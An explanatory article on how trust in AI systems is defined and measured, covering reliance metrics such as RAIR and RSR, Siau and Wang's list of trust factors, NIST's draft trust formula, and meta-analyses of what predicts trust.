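# What builds trust in AI systems, and whether explanations and testing make that trust accurate

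## What trust in an AI system means and how it is measured

Trust in an AI system is a person's attitude that the system will help them in a situation where it could fail them. Psychologists and engineers studied this attitude toward other kinds of automation before AI became common, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. The practical worry is still much the same, that people who trust a system too much act on its mistakes and people who trust it too little reject useful help. A loan officer who works with an AI credit score can make both errors.

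For years researchers and companies mostly asked how to raise trust. That makes sense only if a system deserves more trust than it gets, and no system deserves trust on every output. A growing body of research therefore asks whether people accept a system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To answer that, researchers need to distinguish several ideas that people treat as the same in everyday speech, and measure each one. These measures can give quite different results for the same person.

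### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Many definitions go back to a 1995 model of trust inside organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. Under their definition, a person who trusts is willing to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of the field by Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), explains that people can cooperate without trust when they have nothing to lose. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also named three qualities that make someone worth trusting: ability, benevolence toward the person who trusts, and integrity. For a machine, performance replaces ability, while the way it works and the purpose it serves replace the other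 two.

Lee and See (2004) extended the idea of trust to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. As an attitude, trust is distinct from reliance, which is what a person does with the system's output, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust for a given task.

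Trust and reliance can easily differ. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. A customer who does trust the adviser may still decide that a particular recommendation is mistaken. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system, whatever they think of it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on AI advisers for personal and moral questions, starts from the observation that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives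 it.

Reliance on an AI system can go wrong in two ways. Lee and See called them misuse and disuse. Most AI researchers now speak of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct output. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct output and rejects wrong output because they can tell the two apart. A person who does so by luck, or because the system happened to agree with what they already thought, is not relying on it appropriately.

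Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Researchers use "calibrated trust" in two senses and do not always say which they mean. A person has calibrated trust overall if they believe a system is right four times in five and it is. Case-by-case calibration is much more demanding because the person must trust each output according to how likely it is to be correct.

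### Trust from understanding and trust from performance

Trust can match a system's quality by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so users who trust a system because of its interface will often be right. But if the developers made the model worse without telling users and left the interface unchanged, those users would trust it as much as before. The paper calls such trust unwarranted. Trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust.

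An experimenter can therefore test how much of users' trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the model's real quality (for example, by handicapping the model or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measuring trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of it was warranted. The paper adds that trust always concerns a specific "contract", a behaviour that the user expects the system to keep up. A hospital may trust a model to be accurate but have no grounds for trusting it to protect patients' privacy.

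Warranted trust in an AI system can be intrinsic or extrinsic. In what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, the user sees how the system reasons and finds that this fits their idea of how one ought to reason about such a problem. A patient may likewise trust a doctor who justifies a claim by citing respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of how the system performs and does not require seeing its inner workings. An example is a patient's trust in a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for strict examinations.

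The case for explanations rests on intrinsic trust. Researchers use "explanation" broadly, for anything a system shows its users as a reason for its output, whether or not it reflects how the system produced that output. This breadth is a problem for the argument because intrinsic trust requires users to understand the model's true reasoning and to already have some idea of what good reasoning looks like for the task. An explanation that misdescribes the model fails the first condition, however sensible it sounds. A small decision tree (a model that works through a short series of yes-or-no questions) is as open to inspection as a model can be, but a layperson who reads one built for an expert medical task fails the second condition and gains no grounds for trust, having nothing to compare it with.

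Extrinsic trust is a reason to test AI systems, because it rests on the user's trust in the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources of extrinsic trust: the opinion of experts who have examined the system, its record in actual use, and test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers. Records from actual use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases they include. A developer can build a test set to check a particular contract, such as equal performance across racial groups, but good results on it may not carry over to the cases users bring. Any of these sources can also mislead if the world has changed since the evaluation, or if the chosen score does not measure what users care about.

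The same paper uses a thought experiment to connect both routes to the question of right and wrong outputs. Suppose a model for a yes-or-no task is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but users learn that it does much better on some kinds of case than on others. Its overall accuracy is unchanged, but they can now trust it on the kinds of case it handles well. For Jacovi and colleagues, then, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and has little to do with its average accuracy. An explanation might supply such a pattern, and so might a test record broken down by type of case, but a single accuracy figure cannot.

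### One hundred answers

An example shows why researchers insist on this. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna and Ben each accept 72 of the 80 right answers, but Anna also accepts 18 of the 20 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 6. Carl has read that the system is right 80% of the time, so he accepts 80 answers at random. Since each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

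| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 90 | 74 |
| Anna with an aid | 76 (95%) | 19 (95%) | 95 | 77 |
| Ben | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 | 86 |
| Carl | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 68 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 100 | 80 |

Anna accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so her decisions are unrelated to whether the AI is correct. Ben can tell many of the wrong answers from the right ones. He also gets more answers right than the AI does alone. Researchers call this outcome complementarity, and it is the usual argument for keeping a human in the process.

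Suppose Anna now gets an aid, such as a short explanation beside each answer, and her acceptances rise to 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones. A researcher who treats acceptance as a sign of trust would report that the aid built trust, and could add that her decisions improved from 74 correct to 77. Both statements would be true, but Anna would still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

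Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general rule behind this. If a person cannot tell right advice from wrong on a two-option task, then

expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

where A is the share of answers the person accepts and p is the AI's own accuracy. With p at 0.8, every extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.6 of a point of accuracy, so Anna's five extra points bring her three. The formula never gives a result above p. The best such a person can do is to accept everything, at which point the human contributes nothing.

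Carl's acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, so on average he looks perfectly calibrated. But he scores 68, 12 fewer than if he had accepted every answer, because he rejects 16 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. Matching the system's accuracy doesn't help him unless he has some idea which answers to doubt.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose an index of the quality of reliance. It runs from 0, the lowest accuracy anyone could reach at the person's rate of acceptance, to 1, the highest. Ben scores 0.7. Anna scores 0.2 both with and without the aid. Carl also scores 0.2, which is the score for blind rejection at these rates when one answer in five is wrong.

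Anna would do better by accepting more of the AI's answers, yet by the usual definition her main problem is over-reliance, because 18 of her 26 mistakes are wrong answers she accepted. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) find the same contradiction in the experimental literature, where human-AI teams often score below the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, while most of the loss comes from bad advice that people accepted, which suggests too much.

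They split the loss into two parts. They first calculate the score of an ideally rational person who chooses, on every case, between their own answer and the AI's. Then they calculate the best score such a person could reach if they had to choose the AI exactly as often as the real participant did. The gap between those two scores is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second score and the participant's actual score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following the AI on the wrong cases. Someone with a mistaken idea of how often the AI is right may only need to see its accuracy rate, whereas someone who fails to tell good advice from bad may need stronger incentives to look closely, or a better display of the information.

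Current experiments have produced results like Anna's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that combines several kinds of input, plain-language explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations changed people's willingness to follow the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily explain. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

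### Questionnaires

Because trust is an attitude, the direct way to measure it is to ask people about it. In a well-known scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system. Researchers add up or average each person's ratings to get a single score, which they can compare across studies that use the same scale.

Many studies use other questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used two parts of another questionnaire, one on trust in the system and one on a person's general propensity to trust. Schemmer and colleagues report high internal consistency for their items (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89), which means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. This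 suggests that the measurement has little noise, but it does not establish that the items capture the attitude Lee and See had in mind.

A more specific objection is that the total score usually computed from the Jian scale treats confidence as the opposite of suspicion and wariness. Visser and colleagues collect arguments that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. On this view, a person can have plenty of both and use a system willingly while monitoring it, which is arguably the best attitude toward a tool that is usually right. On a combined scale, that person scores near the middle, like somebody with no opinion. Visser and colleagues concede that the two-dimensional view has had little empirical testing, and that researchers understand distrust much less well than trust.

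Jacovi and colleagues raise a different problem, with the tasks participants are given. If trust requires vulnerability, participants doing a trivial task with nothing at stake have no occasion to trust anything, so their ratings measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. The team checked a collection of language datasets that researchers use to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and enough risk for the question of trust to be meaningful.

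Recent evidence suggests that trust ratings predict behaviour moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. The correlation with their use of the AI's explanations was weaker (r = 0.26), and participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These figures don't show whether participants followed the right advice.

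### Measures of behaviour

Reliance is visible, so researchers can count it. The simplest counts, as He and colleagues define them in *Knowing About Knowing*, are these:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions the person changed to match the AI ÷ decisions where the two disagreed at first

For estimates on a scale, such as the price of a house, researchers use the weight of advice:

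weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a buyer guesses that a house is worth 200,000, the AI estimates 300,000, and the buyer settles on 250,000, the buyer has moved half the distance to the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the house is worth 290,000, in which case the buyer should have moved further, or 190,000, in which case the buyer should have kept the original guess. None of these three measures depends on whether the advice was good.

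Schemmer and colleagues designed a pair of measures that do. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. The researchers keep only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person dropped a wrong answer for right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

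relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

They leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's, because if the person then keeps that answer, there is no way to tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

Anna and Ben can illustrate this too, with some added assumptions. Suppose both first answer all 100 questions on their own. Of the 80 questions that the AI gets right, each of them initially answers 60 correctly. Of the 20 that it gets wrong, Anna initially answers 5 correctly and Ben 15. Neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

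| | Correct alone | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65 | 90% | 60% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 74 |
| Anna with an aid | 65 | 95% | 80% | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 77 |
| Ben | 75 | 78% | 37% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 86 |

Some of Ben's advantage in the earlier table comes from knowing more. He avoided many of the AI's errors because he had the right answer before he saw the wrong one, whereas Anna shared 15 of the AI's 20 mistakes from the start. Ben also keeps his right answers far more often than she does, and RSR measures only this second difference.

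The two measures have to be read together. Anna's aid raised her RAIR from 60% to 80%, but her RSR fell by the same amount. Anyone who switches to the AI's answer at a fixed rate, whether or not it is right, will have a RAIR equal to that rate and an RSR equal to the remainder, so the two add up to 100%. Only a sum above 100% is a sign that the person can tell right AI answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a real trade-off of this sort. Explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only marked important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

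The same arithmetic applies to Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave advice without explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, for a sum of 101.5%. Participants therefore gave in to wrong advice almost as often (28.1% of the time) as to right advice (29.6%). Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but it reflects a reluctance to change their answers more than an ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell slightly to 69.5%, for a sum of about 108%. This is a modest improvement in discrimination, and the result was at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust ratings were almost the same without the highlighting (4.45 out of 7) as with it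 (4.40), so researchers using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

These measures require people to give a first answer without the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people who have already given an answer may stick to it. They prefer to study people who see the case and the advice together. Researchers using that design can still count how often people accept right and wrong advice, but they can't tell how the advice changed people's answers.

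### Eight combinations

When a person makes a first decision, gets advice from an AI and then makes a final decision, each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and found three ways of classifying these outcomes. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, ten used the "appropriateness" view from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which classifies outcomes by whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

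| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
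| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's suggestion and then decides. In the top row, the doctor was wrong, saw the same wrong diagnosis from the AI and stayed wrong. In the fifth row, the doctor was right but changed their mind after seeing the AI's wrong suggestion. The traditional view calls both cases over-reliance, although the doctor in the top row would have made the mistake anyway. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know whether the AI does harm, and only the fifth row counts against RSR.

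The bottom row causes the opposite problem. The doctor and the AI agree on the right diagnosis, the doctor keeps it, and the traditional view counts this as appropriate reliance. In an easy task most cases will be of this kind, so participants can score very well without ever judging the AI's advice. In the third through sixth rows, the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. RAIR and RSR are calculated only from these rows. In the second and seventh rows, the person abandons an answer that the AI shares. This can correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word for it.

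Researchers use the term "over-reliance" inconsistently. In the fourth row, a doctor corrects a mistake because of good advice. The dominance view calls this "beneficial over-reliance", but elsewhere the term means a fault. Raees and Papangelis are not quite consistent either, because the over-reliance formula in their appendix counts only right decisions that became wrong, which excludes the top row of their table. The appendix also inverts the fraction for the weight of advice. Comparing over-reliance rates from two papers therefore requires checking what each paper counted.

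Their main conclusion is that trust ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate. People may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which is not evidence that either is right. Simpler behavioural counts, such as the agreement fractions reported in eight of the 22 studies and the switch fractions reported in eight, also fail to distinguish good advice from bad. Final accuracy, the most common measure (16 studies), has the weakness shown by the example of Anna's aid.

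The review also gives reasons for caution about the better measures. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake, and seven used simulated AI. Nearly all looked at one-off decisions, not at how reliance develops as people get to know a system. Every measure that separates right advice from wrong also requires a known correct answer. A classifier's verdict on a hotel review can be checked against one, but there may be no single correct answer for a chatbot's draft letter or the moral advice in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Raees and Papangelis call for different measures for such outputs, but researchers have barely begun to develop them.

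Opinion polls are the broadest kind of trust questionnaire, and those on AI currently find a good deal of suspicion. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and the United States show a public "more wary than wowed" that also distrusts the executives who promote the technology. In Britain, three in five people told YouGov that they were not fans of the big AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (October 2026). The British figure measures attitudes to companies, and a person who dislikes a company may still use its chatbot every day and believe most of what it writes.

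## The lists of factors said to build trust

Advice on getting people to trust AI often takes the form of a list. One of the best known is in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics* (Siau and Wang, 2018), a seven-page article for business readers. The list's twelve items range from a robot's appearance to people's fear of losing their jobs. Siau and Wang drew on earlier writing about trust between people, in online commerce and in machines, but they ran no tests of their own. The evidence for the items comes from other researchers and is uneven.

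### Three groups and two stages

Siau and Wang begin with three groups of characteristics. The human group covers personality and a general willingness to trust, which varies with experience and culture. The environment group covers the task, the surrounding culture, and institutions. Institutions help because people trust more readily when a situation looks normal and when promises, contracts, guarantees or regulations protect them. The technology group covers a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose, the same three qualities that Lee and See used for machines.

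Siau and Wang argue that the first two groups of factors work in much the same way whatever a person is deciding to trust. Someone with a trusting nature is more willing to depend on a new colleague or a new gadget, and a company with a good reputation can more easily sell its services, whether people or technology provide them. Their specific advice therefore concerns the technology, and they divide it between initial trust, which people form before they have any experience of a system, and continuing trust, which develops with use.

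| Stage | Factor | Why it should affect trust |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Representation | People bond more easily with a machine that resembles a human or a loyal animal |
| Initial | Image | Books and films about AI out of control make people wary |
| Initial | Reviews from other users | Good reviews raise trust and bad ones lower it |
| Initial | Transparency and explainability | People need to know how a system works and what it will do |
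| Initial | Trialability | Trying a system first helps people understand it |
| Continuing | Usability and reliability | A system should be easy to use and should not fail unexpectedly |
| Continuing | Collaboration and communication | Most people will work alongside AI, so the exchange must go smoothly |
| Continuing | Sociability and bonding | An owner may grow attached to a robot dog that shows affection |
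| Continuing | Security and privacy | People avoid systems that seem dangerous or careless with data |
| Continuing | Interpretability | Users want the reasons for a conclusion |
| Continuing | Job replacement | People whose jobs are at risk may not want to trust AI |
| Continuing | Goal congruence | People fear a capable system whose goals differ from theirs |

These factors are very different in kind. Reliability is a property of a particular system, while image and job replacement concern AI as a whole. A translator who expects to lose work to a translation program may still think highly of its translations. Explanation also appears twice, under two names.

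Some recent evidence supports the division into stages. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), a small study of a research tool, asked participants what made them trust its output. All the experienced users mentioned accuracy, reliability and familiarity with the workflow. Eight of the nine novices stressed transparency and explanations, as one would expect of people with no record of performance to judge by. But the study did not follow novices as they gained experience, and several of the experienced users also wanted to see references or reasoning.

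The fullest source on the size of each factor's effect is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 results from 104 articles and expressed each result as a correlation with trust, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relationship. The articles date from before May 2023, so they contain very little about chatbots like ChatGPT.

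### Appearance

Representation is the form an AI system takes for its users, whether a robot with a face, a cartoon assistant, a voice, or a plain box on a screen. Siau and Wang expect human-like forms to raise trust because people can connect with them emotionally. Researchers usually measure how human a system seems by asking people. In the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, people rate a robot on five-point scales between opposites such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". Other researchers give one group a human-like version of a system and another group a plain version, then compare the groups' trust in it.

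On average, people trust AI systems more when they seem more human. Yu finds a correlation of 0.32 between human-likeness and trust, or 0.28 without one extreme study. Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 102 articles, report that people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had human features. However, the review also describes a study of care robots in which people found a very human-like robot less trustworthy than a more mechanical one. This might be due to the uncanny valley effect, in which figures that look almost human can make people uneasy.

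In one experiment in the same review, appearance affected trust later on as well as at the start. People at first expected less of a human-like virtual agent than of a machine-like one, but trust in the human-like agent fell less when the agents' performance got worse. That smaller drop could help a good system keep its users after a temporary lapse, but it would also make users slower to notice a lasting decline. Jacovi and colleagues judge trust by whether it changes when the system's quality changes, and by that test the human-like appearance made trust less warranted.

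An AI agent's appearance can also create trust in unrelated qualities, such as its respect for privacy. Lockey and colleagues cite a study in which people shared private data more willingly with a virtual agent that could speak and move around than with one that spoke but stood still. They were also more confident that the moving agent would respect their privacy.

### Explanation and trial

Siau and Wang reason that people need to understand how an AI application works, and what it will do under given conditions, before they can trust it. Explanations should supply that understanding. Two common ways to check whether they do are to ask users how transparent the system seems or how well they understand it, and to show them a new case and ask them to predict the system's output. Someone who understands a loan-scoring model, for example, should be able to say whether it will reject an applicant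 with a high income and a recent default. The prediction test is harder to pass, because an explanation can make people feel they understand a system they still cannot predict.

On average, explanations and other forms of transparency raise trust. Yu's estimate is 0.26, and 0.25 when she counts only experiments, so the relationship does not arise merely because trusting people describe systems as transparent. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies. The content of the explanation matters too. In an experiment that Lockey and colleagues describe, students received grades from an AI tool. When a grade was lower than expected, explaining why the procedure was fair reduced the loss of trust, but adding details of how the tool had calculated the grade did not help.

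In a second, well-known experiment in their review, people who asked to jump the queue at a photocopier got their way more often when they gave a reason, even one with no content. If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, explaining a wrong answer can increase trust as much as explaining a right one. Lockey and colleagues note that explanations are especially troublesome when they make an incorrect result look plausible.

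Trialability is the chance to try a system before having to depend on it. The term comes from Everett Rogers's research on how innovations spread, where it is one of five features that speed up adoption. Siau and Wang think trying a system increases understanding, which increases trust. Questionnaires measure it by asking people whether they had a proper opportunity to try a product before deciding to use it. Experimenters can do better by letting a random half of the participants try the system first.

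Siau and Wang support this item with a remark by Monika Hengstler and colleagues that resistance to new technology tends to come from people who do not use it. This is weak evidence that trials build trust, because resistant people may simply stay away. Similarly, Yu reports a correlation of 0.20 between trust and previous experience with AI, but experience may build trust or trusting people may seek out AI. The correlation also varies widely, and Yu estimates that its true value lies between −0.14 and 0.54 across most settings.

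A trial can lower trust as well as raise it. Lockey and colleagues report that unreliable performance early in a person's experience may damage trust more than the same failure later. This makes offering trials risky for sellers, but it also gives buyers a chance to find out that a system is bad. How much they learn depends on what they try, and someone who tests a tax assistant on three simple questions learns little about how it handles a foreign pension.

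### Ease of use and reliability

Siau and Wang treat usability and reliability as a single item. A system should be easy and intuitive to use, do its tasks consistently, and not crash. The two should be treated separately, because a system can be pleasant to use but often wrong.

The most common measure of usability is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in the 1980s. Users rate ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and a simple formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements is about whether the system's output is correct. A broader approach follows the international standard on usability, which covers effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Researchers can measure effectiveness by counting errors or judging the quality of the result, efficiency by timing tasks, and satisfaction by asking about frustration or enjoyment.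 The Single Usability Metric combines task completion, time, errors and satisfaction in one score.

Ease of use could raise trust because users may take a smooth interface as a sign of competent engineering, or because they may make fewer mistakes of their own and so have fewer failures to blame on the system. There is little direct evidence on this for AI. Yu's "performance" category combines ease of use with accuracy and reliability, so her result cannot show what ease of use contributes by itself. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still listed "What User Experience Metrics Influence User Trust?" among its open research questions.

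Reliability is the most obvious factor on the list. Researchers measure it with error rates and with consistency rates, such as how often a system gives the same answer to a repeated question. Both are necessary because a system that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent. People cannot see these rates directly, so they learn about them from experience or from other people's reports, and the effect on trust depends on what they notice.

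That may be why performance affects trust less than one might expect. Several experiments in Lockey and colleagues' review found that trust falls as a system's accuracy falls, but Yu's average for performance is 0.24. The figure is 0.36 in correlational studies, which often ask the same people how well a system performs and how much they trust it. In experiments it is 0.15, or about 2% of the variation in trust. The experiments are closer to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, but a short session may contain too few errors for participants to notice a difference in accuracy.

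People can also respond to reliability in ways that are hard to justify. Lockey and colleagues describe a large street game in which teams often distrusted and ignored automated advice, even though it was entirely accurate and they had been told they needed it to progress. In another study, people judged a system less trustworthy after it made errors but did not always stop following its instructions. Stanton and Jensen mention that people may overreact to errors because they expect machines to be flawless, and so lose more trust after a machine's mistake than after the same mistake by a human adviser.

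### Earlier and later lists

Siau and Wang's groups resemble those in an earlier review based on stronger evidence. Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined 127 experiments, published between 2002 and mid-2013, in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They found three layers of trust. Dispositional trust depends on traits of the person, such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system or has experienced with it. It changes with the system's performance and with design features that affect how users interpret that performance.

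The last distinction helps in reading Siau and Wang's table. An assistant's friendly voice and its error rate both shape learned trust, but the voice works by changing how users see the errors. Hoff and Bashir aim their recommendations at appropriate trust and identify conditions under which trust does or does not lead to reliance, while Siau and Wang advise practitioners to "maximize" the features on their list.

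In 2020 Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley reviewed about two decades of experiments on trust in AI. They distinguished cognitive trust, a judgement about whether a system is dependable, from emotional trust, a feeling toward it. They linked cognitive trust to a system's tangibility (whether it has a physical presence), transparency, reliability, and "immediacy" behaviours, such as responsiveness, that make it seem close. They linked human-likeness mainly to emotional trust. This explains how the owner of Siau and Wang's robot dog could feel affection for it without believing it was competent.

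Glikson and Woolley also found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual assistants, and in AI embedded invisibly in other software, commonly starts high and falls. If so, designers who try to raise initial trust in embedded AI may be adding to expectations that users will soon lower with experience. Lockey and colleagues caution that some of the underlying studies measured liking, attraction or general opinions of AI and called the result trust, which makes the causes of trust hard to isolate.

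### NIST's formula

The NIST draft, numbered IR 8332, went further than a list and proposed a formula. Stanton and Jensen start from the observation that two people can react differently to the same machine. They call a person's general readiness to trust AI "user trust potential" and multiply it by how trustworthy the system seems to that person for a given task:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

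perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

All of these run from 0 to 1. User experience is mostly usability. Technical trustworthiness combines nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each one, the user judges how much it matters for the task (its pertinence) and whether the system has enough of it given the risk (its sufficiency):

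perceived technical trustworthiness = sum of (pertinence × sufficiency) over the nine characteristics

pertinence = the user's rating of the characteristic ÷ the sum of all nine ratings

sufficiency = the characteristic's measured value ÷ the risk of the task, from 1 to 10

In Stanton and Jensen's two examples, a doctor in a critical care unit uses an AI system for diagnosis, and a student uses one to choose music. Both systems are 90% accurate, and both users rate the importance of accuracy at 9 out of 10. The doctor's nine ratings add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9 ÷ 65, or 0.14 (the draft gives 0.12 by mistake). The student cares less about the other characteristics, so the student's ratings add up to 44 and accuracy has a weight of 0.20. The risk is 10 for the diagnosis and 2 for the music, so 90% accuracy gives a sufficiency of 0.09 for the doctor and 0.45 for the student. Accuracy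 therefore adds about 0.012 to the doctor's trust in the technology and 0.092 to the student's.

Doing the same for all nine characteristics gives totals of about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music system. The music system scores four times as high, although the draft gives it 5% for safety and zero for privacy. That is reasonable up to a point, since a bad song choice does little harm. But the formula makes scores oddly low for dangerous work. With the risk at 10, a system that scored 100% on every characteristic would reach only 0.10, and multiplying by the other two terms could only lower it. If the result is a likelihood of trusting, as the draft suggests, a doctor would have at most a one in ten chance of trusting even a perfect system.

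The multiplication by user experience matters more for the question of whether trust is deserved. Doubling the usability score doubles predicted trust, just as doubling every technical score would. A company could make up for a much less accurate system with a much better interface, and the formula would predict the same trust. This may well be an accurate description of users. Stanton and Jensen say they are describing perceptions, and that a system's real quality counts only "insofar as it is perceived by the user". They also call the formula illustrative and leave open how to measure pertinence, sufficiency and risk.

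NIST never finished the draft. It withdrew the document on 4 January 2023 but kept it available for historical purposes. NIST gave no reason in the notice and named no replacement.

### Which factors matter most

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) was the first meta-analysis devoted to trust in AI, and it pooled data from 65 articles. It grouped factors by whether they concerned the person, the AI system or their shared context, categories close to Siau and Wang's. All three categories predicted trust, as did many individual factors, including reliability and human-likeness. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of the factors "have no bearing on AI performance". *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports that human characteristics had small overall effects in this research, and that the known factors predicted trust least well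 for chatbots.

Yu's larger analysis allows a closer comparison. The table's middle column gives the average correlation with trust, followed by its margin of error (a 95% confidence interval). The last column shows how much the correlation varies across settings, leaving out the most extreme fifth of cases.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the system | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) | 0.56 to 0.85 |
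| Attitude toward technology in general | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.93) | 0.18 upwards |
| Social influence | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65) | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Quality of the system's information | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Human-likeness | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.42) | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Quality of interaction | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.53) | −0.11 to 0.74 |
| Transparency | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Performance | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | −0.09 to 0.56 |
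| Experience with AI | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.14 to 0.54 |

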